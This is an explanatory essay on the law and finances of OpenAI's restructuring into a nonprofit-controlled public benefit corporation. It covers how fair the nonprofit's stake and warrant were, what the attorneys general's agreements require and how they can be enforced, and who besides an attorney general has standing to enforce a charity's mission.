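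Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, because the principles it published in 2026 do not mention the promise. The report probably goes too far, since the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. OpenAI does say in *Our principles* that it must be ready to update its positions and that it will be open about when and why its principles change. Leaving out the promise without explanation is a poor way to withdraw a commitment that an attorney general had relied on, but the omission suggests that OpenAI's leaders are not eager to act on the promise.

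Once the rival had built safe AGI, OpenAI might seem to have achieved its purpose, as the March of Dimes largely had after the polio vaccine. Cy-près could then apply, but only if the purpose was complete. OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that it had come to see its mission as "a continuous objective" that went beyond building any single system. On that view, someone would still have to ensure that AGI kept benefiting everyone. The nonprofit would no longer need its own laboratory to do this, and grants that brought AGI to hospitals and schools would be much closer to its purpose than they were in 2024.

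## What is the public owed when a charity's assets move into a business?

A charity may sell property to a business or exchange it for shares, but it must receive fair value. If it accepts too low a price, it can lose much of its wealth to investors even if it keeps its purpose and its control of the business. OpenAI's critics argued that this happened in the recapitalization.

The rule follows from the ban on private gain. If a charity sells a building worth $10 million to one of its directors for $6 million, the director has in effect taken $4 million of charitable money. The charity must also use the proceeds for its purposes. In Delaware, directors with a personal interest in a deal must prove that the price was entirely fair, as the Kirby Foundation's directors did.

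Fair value usually means what a willing, well-informed buyer would pay a willing, well-informed seller in an open market. The Kirby Foundation could look up the price of its shares, but OpenAI's nonprofit had no market price to consult because nobody traded what it owned. A valuer can price intellectual property by estimating what it would earn under licence, although an AI model may be obsolete within a year or two. Ordinary profits can be valued by forecasting them and discounting for risk and delay. A right to profits above some threshold is harder to price because it works like a stock option, paying nothing if the company does moderately well and a great deal if it does extremely well. Buyers also usually pay more per share for a block that lets them run the company, and lawyers call this extra amount the control premium.

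### Health insurers that became businesses

Most American experience with these valuations comes from health care. A spokesperson for Delaware's attorney general told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the state rarely intervenes in corporations at the charter level, and that when it does, the case usually involves a nonprofit hospital.

In the 1980s, nonprofit health plans began converting into for-profit companies to raise capital, and regulators often accepted low valuations. When the California health plan PacifiCare converted in 1984, it gave $360,000 to charity. About a year later, a stock offering valued the company at roughly $45 million. Health Net's 1992 conversion provided $300 million to endow the California Wellness Foundation. But Health Net's executives bought a fifth of the new company for about $1.5 million, and by 1996 their shares were worth around $300 million.

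In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a new subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, sold about a fifth of the shares to the public and kept the rest. Blue Cross argued that it owed charity nothing because the parent was still a nonprofit. State regulators accepted this at first, then changed their position after consumer groups and legislators objected. In 1996 Blue Cross agreed to put its full value, more than $3 billion, into two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

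The WellPoint case is the closest precedent for OpenAI, which also put its business into a subsidiary and said the charity continued as its parent. The main difference is that the money in California went to new foundations separate from WellPoint, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit kept its own stake and shares most of its directors with the company.

States then wrote the lessons into statutes. Nebraska and California both passed review laws for hospital sales in 1996. California's attorney general must consider whether the charity will receive fair market value, whether insiders will profit, and whether the parties have manipulated the price downwards. More than twenty states had similar laws within a few years.

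In 2003, Maryland used its law to stop a conversion. CareFirst, the region's nonprofit Blue Cross insurer, wanted to become a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint, which had originally offered $1.3 billion. The state's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, held public hearings and rejected the deal. He found that the board had not obtained a fair price or shown that CareFirst needed to convert, and he objected to the large executive bonuses the board had approved. Maryland's statute let him approve the sale only if it was in the public interest, whereas Jennings and Bonta had no such power over OpenAI's price.

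### The exchange of 2019

OpenAI's nonprofit first exchanged its assets for a financial claim in 2019. According to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, it moved "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed, and all its employees, to the for-profit subsidiary. In return it kept control and a residual claim on any profits left after investors and employees had reached their caps.

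According to Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, OpenAI's earliest investors could earn up to 100 times their money. Microsoft accepted lower multiples. It invested $1 billion in 2019 for up to $20 billion in profits and $2 billion in 2021 for up to $12 billion, and agreed in 2023 to invest $10 billion for up to $60 billion.

OpenAI's lawyers have said that an independent appraiser set the value of what the nonprofit received in 2019. The exchange is hard to prove unfair at the time. The laboratory had no commercial product, its research could date quickly, and the nonprofit could not have sold its staff as an asset because they were free to leave. But the nonprofit's residual claim was very remote. The subsidiary had to pay out all the capped returns before the nonprofit shared in what remained, and an OpenAI witness testified that the caps came to "north of $250 billion", which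 few companies were worth in 2019.

The nonprofit's upside was unlimited, as people often said, but the threshold at which it began was also rising. Microsoft's $60 billion cap was to grow by 20 percent a year from January 2025. At that rate it would double in under four years and pass $370 billion after ten increases.

By late 2024 OpenAI as a whole was worth $157 billion, but valuation experts consulted for Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* could not say whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. Chan Loui noticed that OpenAI's tax return listed no "controlled entities", which probably meant the nonprofit was entitled to at most half of future profits. On that basis, its financial claim was worth at most $78.5 billion. The value of its legal control would have been additional.

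### Musk's bid

In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of OpenAI. The board rejected the offer within days. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped organise Not for Private Gain, said in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that people had expected the nonprofit to receive a stake worth about $30 billion under the first plan. Musk's offer was more than three times that.

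This cash offer may be weaker evidence of market value than cash offers normally are, because it came from a competitor who was suing OpenAI and said he would withdraw it if OpenAI remained a charity. He may have cared more about obstructing the conversion than about buying the assets.

Musk's bid looks less generous when compared with the recapitalization. A funding round two months later valued OpenAI at $300 billion, so Musk had offered about 32 percent of the company's value for everything the nonprofit owned. In the recapitalization, the nonprofit received a 26 percent stake and a warrant, and it kept control of OpenAI. The stake was worth more than Musk's bid mainly because OpenAI's valuation had risen so much since he made it.

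### The 26 percent stake

The recapitalization replaced the residual claim with ordinary shares. If 26 percent of the company was worth $130 billion, the whole company was worth $500 billion. Fortune valued Microsoft's 27 percent at around $135 billion, which implies the same total. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

The stake's value has changed with OpenAI's valuation:

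| Date | Value of OpenAI | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | $500 billion | $130 billion |
| 31 December 2025 | About $539 billion, if the stake was still 26 percent | $140.2 billion |
| 2026 funding round | $852 billion | About $222 billion, before dilution |

The last figure is too high, because issuing new shares to raise money reduces existing shareholders' percentages. If new investors had received a tenth of the company, for example, the nonprofit's 26 percent would have fallen to 23.4 percent, worth about $199 billion.

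The December figure comes from OpenAI's first tax filing since the recapitalization, which the New York Times reported on 1 December 2026. According to the article, quoted at length in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation held about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, consisting of the $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. It had more net assets than Harvard or the Gates Foundation, though it had started the year with about $14 million on hand. The figures were eleven months old when the Times reported them, so they do not reflect the higher valuations of 2026.

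The Foundation has given away very little of this wealth so far. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. It has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026). Despite its name, it is not a private foundation in tax law, so it has no minimum annual payout, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy pointed out. A private foundation generally has to distribute about 5 percent of its investment assets each year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. To pay that, the Foundation would have to sell a lot of shares, which could push the price down.

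### How the warrant works

A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a set price. If that price is $100 and the shares are worth $130 when the warrant expires, the holder gains $30 a share, but if the shares are worth $100 or less, the holder gains nothing.

According to OpenAI, the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the PBC's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and the number of shares it receives will increase with the price. The price would have to rise by about 16.6 percent a year to reach that level, and the company would then be worth $5 trillion if it had issued no new shares. Any new shares would raise the valuation needed, because the test is the price per share. The price also seems to count only at the end of the 15 years, so the Foundation would receive no additional equity if the price passed the threshold in 2035 but fell back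 below it by 2040.

OpenAI did not say how many shares the warrant covers. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached a valuation of $5 trillion. An ordinary warrant would be worth almost nothing when the share price had only just passed that level, so the real formula may be more generous.

The tax filing gives a better idea of the warrant's value. If the $26.8 billion in share rights is the warrant, as the Chinese report assumes, OpenAI valued it at almost a fifth of the Foundation's equity. In November 2025, before this figure was available, Whitmer worried that the warrant might be "a total fig leaf". That now looks unlikely, but the estimate is still uncertain because the value of a 15-year option on a private company depends heavily on how much the company's share price is likely to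 swing.

### Did the nonprofit give up too much?

The main objection is that the nonprofit gave up its claim to most of OpenAI's profits if the company succeeded on the scale its founders had planned for. In 2019 Brockman wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value it created would go back to the world. Obsolete uses estimates by the economist Anton Korinek to imagine an OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent of that value and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority. A 26 percent stake in that company would be worth about $8 trillion.

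In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls that calculation "deeply silly", but he agrees with the main point because most of the money OpenAI might make lies in futures where it is enormously profitable. He puts the loss at more than $250 billion and thinks one could argue for over $500 billion. He also cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the old caps added up to about $272 billion, which allows a rough comparison. If the company pays out *V* billion dollars in total, the old claim is worth *V* − 272 billion, or nothing if *V* is below 272, and the new stake is worth 0.26 × *V* billion. The two are equal when *V* is about 368.

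| Total profits paid out | Old residual claim | 26 percent stake |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion, plus any gain from the warrant |

The table makes the old claim look better than it was. It leaves out the growth in Microsoft's cap and any money raised after Levine made his estimate, which would both raise the threshold. It also treats a dollar in 2045 as equal to a dollar today. Still, the nonprofit gave up a claim that did best if OpenAI was extremely successful, and received one that pays something in almost any outcome.

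Mowshowitz's larger figure, a loss of over $500 billion, is hard to accept because it is possible only if OpenAI was worth far more than investors were paying. The $500 billion valuation already included the nonprofit's share, as he acknowledges in a correction. The nonprofit received $130 billion of it, so at that valuation it could have lost at most $370 billion, even if investors' shares had been worth nothing. Chan Loui estimates that the nonprofit had a right to at most half the profits, which would make its old claim worth up to $250 billion and its loss at most $120 billion, before counting the warrant. But her estimate came from a tax return, and the nonprofit's share would have risen if investors had reached their caps.

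Public Citizen proposed a different measure. The attorneys general would estimate what OpenAI would be worth with the caps still in place, then make the company pay the nonprofit at least the difference between that value and $500 billion. This could overcharge the company, because part of any increase might come from cheaper access to capital rather than from value taken from the nonprofit. But a seller whose consent is worth $100 billion to the buyer would not normally accept compensation only for its own losses, so the nonprofit should have been able to bargain for some of the gain.

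OpenAI's defenders can reply that the nonprofit's old claim was worth less than it looked. Altman said in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition reduces the chance of profits large enough to reach the caps. Obsolete asks why investors would then have fought so hard to remove them. Investors may have disliked the complicated structure. But even a small chance of trillions is worth a lot, and the nonprofit was entitled to be paid for that chance too.

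Timing gives OpenAI a stronger argument. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor, the board's chair, emphasises that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Money for safety research is most useful before then, and the old claim would have paid nothing until investors had taken hundreds of billions. The argument is less persuasive if the mission is mainly to share the wealth AGI creates, because the old claim would have paid most when there was most to share.

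The price should also include the value of control. According to Obsolete, Mowshowitz thinks control alone should have entitled the nonprofit to 20 to 40 percent of the PBC. That might be reasonable if the nonprofit had sold control, but it kept the power to appoint the PBC's directors and to block unsafe releases, so it was owed compensation only for the control it lost, including its direct management of the business. The nonprofit also lost its exclusive claim to AGI, because Microsoft's licence now covers AGI models until 2032. Whitmer calls this a "poignant loss" for the public. However, the PBC must give the nonprofit free access to its research, models and staff when the nonprofit reasonably needs them. Neither attorney general published a value for any of these rights.

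### What the attorneys general said about the price

The Delaware Department of Justice announced that Jennings had sought fair treatment for the nonprofit "both financially and in terms of access to OpenAI's technology", and that Moelis had helped analyse the deal. Whitmer noted that her Statement of No Objection also depended on her financial advisers finding the economic terms fair. The announcement contains no valuation of the old claim, the new stake or the warrant.

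Bonta's agreement is worded more cautiously. In the memorandum, the California Department of Justice relies on OpenAI's assurance that the nonprofit's deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view". Investment banks use similar language in fairness opinions, which usually state that a price falls within an acceptable range, not that it is the best the seller could have obtained. The memorandum does not give the range.

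OpenAI says that independent financial advisers assisted the nonprofit's board and that the board voted unanimously. This is useful evidence, and Jennings's separate advisers make a gross undervaluation less likely. But almost all the nonprofit's directors were also going to sit on the PBC's board, and the public has never seen the forecasts or the assumptions about the caps. In Maryland, CareFirst's critics could challenge the valuation at public hearings before the commissioner decided. OpenAI's critics had to infer the valuation from a percentage, a share price and, more than a year later, a tax return.

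## What do the 2025 agreements require, and how can they be enforced?

The recapitalization left the nonprofit with control of the business, in addition to its shares and warrant. The California memorandum and the Delaware statement define that control.

The California and Delaware documents have nearly the same terms, judging by the paragraph-by-paragraph comparison in Not For Private Gain (2026). Three terms appear only in the California document: OpenAI will keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the PBC in California, the nonprofit holds charitable assets there that benefit Californians, and OpenAI must notify the attorney general before agreeing to move either headquarters out of the state. The commitment to stay is subject to the mission and to the directors' duties under Delaware law. The comparison lists no commitment that appears only in the Delaware statement.

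### Control through Class N stock

The nonprofit controls the PBC through its Class N shares. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the nonprofit's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them.

The nonprofit's "sole" power over the PBC's directors applies only to appointing them. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the PBC's certificate also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the nonprofit chooses the replacements. Obsolete and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* both mistakenly reported that the nonprofit's sole power covered removals too.

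Shareholders would find this power hard to use. At the recapitalization, the nonprofit had 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft had 27 percent. If each share has one vote and the threshold is two-thirds of all shares, removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would take about 90 percent of the other shares, so it could not happen without Microsoft. This protection will weaken as the PBC issues new shares and the nonprofit's stake shrinks.

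While the nonprofit holds Class N stock, the PBC also needs its written approval to do any of the following:

- amend the PBC's corporate governance guidelines
- amend the article of its certificate that states the mission
- sell material assets or enter a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that usually covers mergers and takeovers
- issue more Class N shares
- create new shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares
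- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder

The nonprofit has no direct power over the chief executive. When its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it needed only a simple majority. The PBC's October 2025 bylaws require two-thirds of its nonemployee directors to dismiss the chief executive, according to evidence that the Columbia law professor David Schizer gave for Musk, reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). If the PBC's directors wanted to keep a chief executive whom the nonprofit wanted to remove, the nonprofit would first have to replace enough of them. Mowshowitz, who otherwise thought the control terms were about as good as anyone could hope for, worried that this extra step would matter a lot in a fast-moving situation.

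### The mission and the rule on safety

The PBC's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's. This requirement alone would not put the mission first, because an ordinary PBC's directors only have to balance it against other interests. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain had warned that OpenAI's directors would owe the mission no higher duty unless the PBC's certificate created one.

The attorneys general obtained such a clause only for decisions on "safety and security issues". In those decisions, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and the clause expressly rules out "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". OpenAI put the clause in Article III of the PBC's certificate. It relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which puts the board in charge of a corporation except where the statute or the certificate provides otherwise. A certificate can therefore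 limit what directors consider.

The rule covers everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, but the memorandum does not otherwise define "safety and security issues". Releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is clearly a safety issue, but lobbying against a safety law may not be. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering such lobbying. Directors use the ordinary balancing for prices, advertising and most other business decisions.

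Directors might also get around the rule because the nonprofit is itself a stockholder. The rule bars them from considering the nonprofit's 26 percent stake as a financial interest, but they could argue that a richer nonprofit can do more for the mission. A judge should be sceptical of that argument, since it would bring shareholders' returns back into the decisions from which the clause excludes them. The coalition fears that the warrant, which pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold, gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed and could bias decisions about releasing models.

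The promise about the nonprofit's own mission has a gap too. The memorandum says the mission in its certificate "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization", which may mean only that the mission did not change on that day. The Delaware Department of Justice's wording, that the mission "will remain in place after the recapitalization", is a little stronger but also doesn't specify for how long. Because the two missions must match, if the nonprofit changed its own, it would also have to change the PBC's and give the attorneys general notice of that second change.

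The documents commit OpenAI less firmly to its Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI. California requires the PBC to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use. Delaware's announcement refers to the PBC "using the principles". Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in Jennings's office calling the Charter "one of the key concessions", but the coalition notes that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the PBC's certificate.

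### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, is the nonprofit's most direct means of intervening in the business. Its task is "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" by which OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had formally requested two delays.

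A resolution of the nonprofit's board dated 15 September 2024 and a separate contract set out the details of these powers. The contract requires the PBC to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". OpenAI must give California's attorney general the contract and any material amendment to it. OpenAI had published neither document by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, so the public cannot check what the earlier practice was or how far the right extends.

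The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the PBC's. The chair may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives whatever the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus any other information they get about safety and security. The memorandum does not require the committee's other members to be independent of the PBC. When the recapitalization took effect, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who was not also on the PBC's board, so any other director on the committee was also a director of the company it oversees. The mission-only rule applies to these directors in both roles.

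The nonprofit must give California's attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. A board could apparently weaken the committee with a few days' notice, while moving its headquarters to Nevada would require three weeks' notice.

### Staff, technology and directors

A part-time board cannot oversee a frontier laboratory without staff and access to the laboratory's work. Under a Support and Services Agreement, the PBC must let the nonprofit use its research, models, software and employees free of charge when the nonprofit reasonably needs them for its mission. Any access to advanced research must preserve the value of the intellectual property. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides, and the PBC cannot end the agreement without the nonprofit's written consent. On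 paper this is one of the nonprofit's best terms, because the PBC would breach the contract if it withheld the information the nonprofit needs to oversee it.

Several terms concern the directors themselves:

- Within a year of the recapitalization, at least one director besides the committee's chair must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, which rules out employees, managers and anyone with a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The PBC's board decides who meets the last part of this test.
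- The PBC must have conflict-of-interest policies and three committees made up only of independent directors, for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance.
- Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on the duties they owe to each. The PBC's chief compliance officer gives the training, together with outside lawyers.

OpenAI must also keep taking measures to reduce risks to "teens and others". The memorandum sets no standard for these measures, so an attorney general would probably have more success with consumer protection law.

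### Reports, meetings and notice

At least once a year, the PBC must publish a report showing its progress towards the mission. The memorandum does not specify what the report should contain, and Delaware law does not require an ordinary PBC to report to the public.

The attorneys general also receive information directly. Members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior members of the PBC must be available every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must help set the agenda in advance and provide timely information about its operations. Both offices could already demand records from a charity, but only after someone decided to open an inquiry.

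The nonprofit's most important duty to inform the attorneys general is to give them 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, or an amendment to the PBC's certificate that removes the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its other Class N rights. A notice counts as filed only if it includes all the material facts. California's attorney general may hire experts to review the proposal, and the nonprofit must pay their reasonable costs.

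### Contract, certificate and existing law

These duties have different legal sources, which affects who can enforce them:

| Source of the duty | Main terms | Who can sue whom |
|---|---|---|
| Charity law that already applied | The nonprofit's directors must serve its purpose with loyalty and care | Attorney general against the nonprofit or its directors |
| The PBC's certificate | The mission, the mission-only rule on safety, Class N rights | The nonprofit against the PBC or its directors |
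| Contracts between the nonprofit and the PBC | The committee's approval right, free staff and technology | The nonprofit against the PBC |
| The agreements with the attorneys general | Reports, meetings, notice, nonprofit-only directors, training, payment of review costs | Attorney general against the nonprofit |

The California memorandum has most of the usual features of a contract. It introduces its terms with "It is therefore agreed", each side gives something up, a named court settles disputes, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. But it also calls OpenAI's commitments "Representations", a word lawyers normally use for statements of fact. OpenAI could argue that a representation it made honestly in 2025 does not become false if its plans change in 2028. That argument would probably fail for terms such as the annual report, which make sense only as promises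 about the future.

A more serious difficulty is that the only parties to the memorandum are California's attorney general and the nonprofit. Many of the terms concern what the PBC must do, but the PBC did not sign, and OpenAI filed the PBC's certificate of incorporation only the day after. If the PBC failed to publish a report, the attorney general would probably have to sue the nonprofit and ask the court to order it to use its control over the PBC. The person who signed for the nonprofit was a deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, one of the operating companies.

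The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. California would struggle to claim damages, because a late report causes the state no loss that a court could easily measure. The natural remedy is a court order requiring OpenAI to keep its promise. The terms are not already a court order, because neither attorney general filed a suit against the restructuring in which a judge could have made them one. After a first breach, California would therefore have to sue for an order, and OpenAI would be in contempt of court only if it then disobeyed that order.

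California's decision not to object depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told the attorney general's office. If OpenAI had misled the office, the attorney general could bring the objections he had held back, and could even ask a court to undo the transaction. But undoing it would be very hard once thousands of employees and investors held the new shares.

Delaware's document is instead a statement by Attorney General Jennings that she does not object, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's commitments as "a condition" of her issuing it. The Office of the Governor of Delaware called it a "Settlement" in the title of *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025), but Jennings had not sued anyone. If OpenAI broke a condition, she could treat her non-objection as void and bring the case she chose not to bring in 2025,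 or argue that OpenAI had made a binding promise in return for her statement. According to Obsolete, both offices expressly relied on the conditions in their statements and reserved the right to go to court. Jennings said after the deal that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom to benefit the public".

Even without the two agreements, the nonprofit's directors would have to serve its purpose, and either attorney general could sue them for failing to. The agreements mainly add specific promises, and it is easier to prove that a specific promise was broken than that a director breached the duty of loyalty. For example, proving that a required report is missing doesn't take an expert witness.

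### If the board gave up its Class N stock

Suppose that in March 2027 the nonprofit's directors decide that its control is holding the company back and that the nonprofit would do more good as a foundation. They propose to surrender the Class N shares and keep the ordinary ones.

Under the memorandum, the decision to relinquish the shares, "if ever, is in the control of the NFP Board", meaning the nonprofit's board. The listed conditions do not include a shareholder vote or court approval.

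It is unclear whether the board would have to notify anyone before surrendering the Class N stock, because surrender is not on the list of events that require notice. If the plan involved amending the PBC's certificate to remove the nonprofit's right to appoint directors, the nonprofit would have to give notice. If the board only handed back the shares, the duty would depend on whether this was a "change of control", which the memorandum does not define. Losing the power to choose the PBC's whole board looks like a change of control in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the phrase usually refers to a buyer acquiring control, and that here no single shareholder would acquire it. They could also argue that the duty covers actions the nonprofit consents to, not actions it takes itself, such as surrendering its shares.

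A sensible board would give notice anyway, since a court would disapprove of a charity giving up control in secret. If the notice reached Bonta's successor at 6 p.m. on Friday 5 March, it would count as filed on Monday 8 March, because anything that arrives after 5 p.m. counts as filed on the next business day. The 21 days would run from that Monday, and the nonprofit could consent no earlier than 29 March. If the notice left out a material fact, such as what the nonprofit would receive in return, the period would not start. Delaware's attorney general would also be entitled to 21 days.

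During that time California's attorney general could demand more information and hire valuers and AI experts at the nonprofit's expense. Neither attorney general could forbid the surrender. To stop it, one of them would have to seek an injunction before the period ended, most likely from the Superior Court in San Francisco or the Delaware Court of Chancery.

In court, the attorney general would rely mainly on charity law. The memorandum itself requires the nonprofit's directors to act to further the mission, with the loyalty and care that Delaware law demands. The attorney general would also argue, as the Not For Private Gain letter did in April 2025, that giving up control would threaten the nonprofit's purpose and so fail the *Oberly* test. If most of the directors also sat on the PBC's board, they would have a conflict of interest, and a Delaware judge might well make them prove that giving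 up control was fair to the nonprofit. The directors would find it almost impossible to defend giving away valuable rights for nothing.

OpenAI's best defense would be that both attorneys general accepted in writing that the nonprofit might one day give up control. But the memorandum settles only who makes the decision, and a board can still breach its duty of loyalty in making it. California's attorney general also reserved all rights. The case would be much closer if the directors had hired independent advisers, left the decision to colleagues with no role at the PBC, and obtained $100 billion for safety research in return for giving up control.

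Surrendering the Class N stock would also end the nonprofit's approval rights, which last only while it holds that stock. The PBC could then amend its mission or delete the safety rule without the nonprofit's consent. The attorneys general might not get advance notice of these changes, because the duty to notify them applies when the nonprofit gives its consent, which would no longer be needed. The committee's approval right and the nonprofit's access to staff and technology rest on separate contracts, and the memorandum does not tie either to Class N stock. Those contracts might survive, but the nonprofit would have to enforce them against a company whose directors it no longer chose.

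### Would the nonprofit use its control?

At the time of the recapitalization, the nonprofit's board had nine members, and all but Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Eight of the nine people with the power to remove the PBC's directors were therefore PBC directors themselves. Even if a second of the nine served only on the nonprofit's board, the other seven could outvote the two. Transformer described the board's members as people who largely defer to Altman. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business.

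The independence rule does not solve this. Obsolete counted four of the PBC's eight directors who might not qualify as independent: Altman, who is an employee, and Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo, whose businesses buy from OpenAI or could profit from its work. If none of the four qualifies, the board lacks an independent majority. But the board judges its own members' outside interests, and it considers every director except Altman independent.

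Not For Private Gain raises the possibility that the nonprofit's directors are loyal mainly to the company, in which case Class N stock would protect them from shareholders such as Microsoft and do nothing for the public. Founders often use shares with special voting rights to keep their own power. The coalition cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit such rights to fend off Musk's takeover bid.

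OpenAI answers that the legal position is what matters, and Taylor wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit". Todor Markov, a former employee who thought the outcome better than he had expected, gives a stronger reply: nonprofit directors owe a duty to the mission whichever other board they sit on, so the attorneys general can act if they neglect it. The attorneys general also required the annual training, the second nonprofit-only director and the mission-only rule, which at least removes the conflict between mission and profit from safety decisions. Overlap also helps in practice, because directors who attend both boards' meetings know what the company is doing.

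Markov's reply works best for failures that outsiders can see. An attorney general could challenge the surrender of Class N stock because it would be a single, documented act. It would be much harder to prove that seven directors kept a colleague on the PBC's board, or allowed a model's release, because they were thinking about the PBC's share price. Not For Private Gain calls for the attorneys general to require the committee to record in writing how it reaches each decision on an important release, at the time it decides. Neither agreement appears to require such records.

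The 21 days' notice gives the attorneys general a warning they previously lacked, as OpenAI's late filing about the 2019 transfer of staff and technology showed. Critics can also object that notice is no substitute for a veto, but the attorneys general did not have a veto before either. Three weeks is enough time to ask for an injunction, though not to repeat a review that took Jennings a year.

The board's freedom to give up Class N stock is harder to defend. Mowshowitz asked what would happen if Altman wanted the board to give it up. OpenAI had promised in May 2025 that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business, and added, "That will not change." The memorandum contains no such promise. It also provides that no understanding outside its text binds either side, so the attorney general could not enforce the May statement as part of the deal. One more sentence would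 have been enough to require a court's approval before the nonprofit surrendered the shares. Investors preparing for a public offering might have resisted that requirement, but they had already accepted a nonprofit that could appoint every director.

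## Can anyone other than an attorney general enforce the mission?

A few other people can, but most of them would have trouble proving that they have the right or would have little reason to try. The rules on standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, have long been narrow for charities. One reason is the old worry about legal costs, and another is that plaintiffs with opposite ideas of a charity's mission could push it in different directions. For example, two people could both say they were suing OpenAI on humanity's behalf, one who thinks it releases its models too quickly and another who thinks it keeps too many of them secret.

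California lists the exceptions in section 5142 of its Corporations Code. Besides the attorney general, these can sue over a breach of charitable trust:

- the corporation itself, or a member suing in its name
- an officer or a director
- a person with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets (a reversionary interest is a right to get property back if a condition fails)
- a relator, meaning a private party who has the attorney general's leave to sue

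Except for relators, anyone who uses the section must notify the attorney general, who may then join the case.

### Directors

The California Supreme Court let members of a charity's own board sue in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964). The college's trustees had decided to teach mainstream medicine, and some who disagreed sued to stop the change. Until then, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California, according to the review of the case law in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The court in *Holt* found "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power". It wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation", but thought the danger came mainly from the general public, since trustees are few and already responsible for managing the charity.

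Directors are well placed to enforce a mission because they see the charity's papers and hear about a bad decision before it takes effect. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that directors who lose their seats after suing may continue the case, so the other directors can't end it by voting the plaintiff off the board.

But a director has to be willing to sue, and nearly all of OpenAI's nonprofit directors at the time of the recapitalization also sat on the board of the company they would be suing. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 left the board within days and so lost the ability to sue as directors.

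### Donors

Donors used to have a weaker position than trustees. The American Law Institute's second *Restatement of Trusts*, published in 1959, expressly denied standing to the settlor, the person whose gift created the trust. Section 94 of the third Restatement, in a volume published in 2012, reversed this. It allows a suit by the attorney general or another appropriate public officer, a co-trustee or successor trustee, a settlor, or "another person who has a special interest in the enforcement of the trust". The comments cite society's interest in honouring donors' reasonable expectations and in better enforcement as reasons for the change.

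California's Court of Appeal allowed a donor to sue in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005). The donor had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA to support basic research. If UCLA did not meet the conditions, the money was to go to another University of California medical school. The donor sued because UCLA had not appointed anyone with the right qualifications, and UCLA replied that only the attorney general could bring such a case. The court disagreed, holding that the attorney general's power did not stop a donor from enforcing the terms of a trust it had created.

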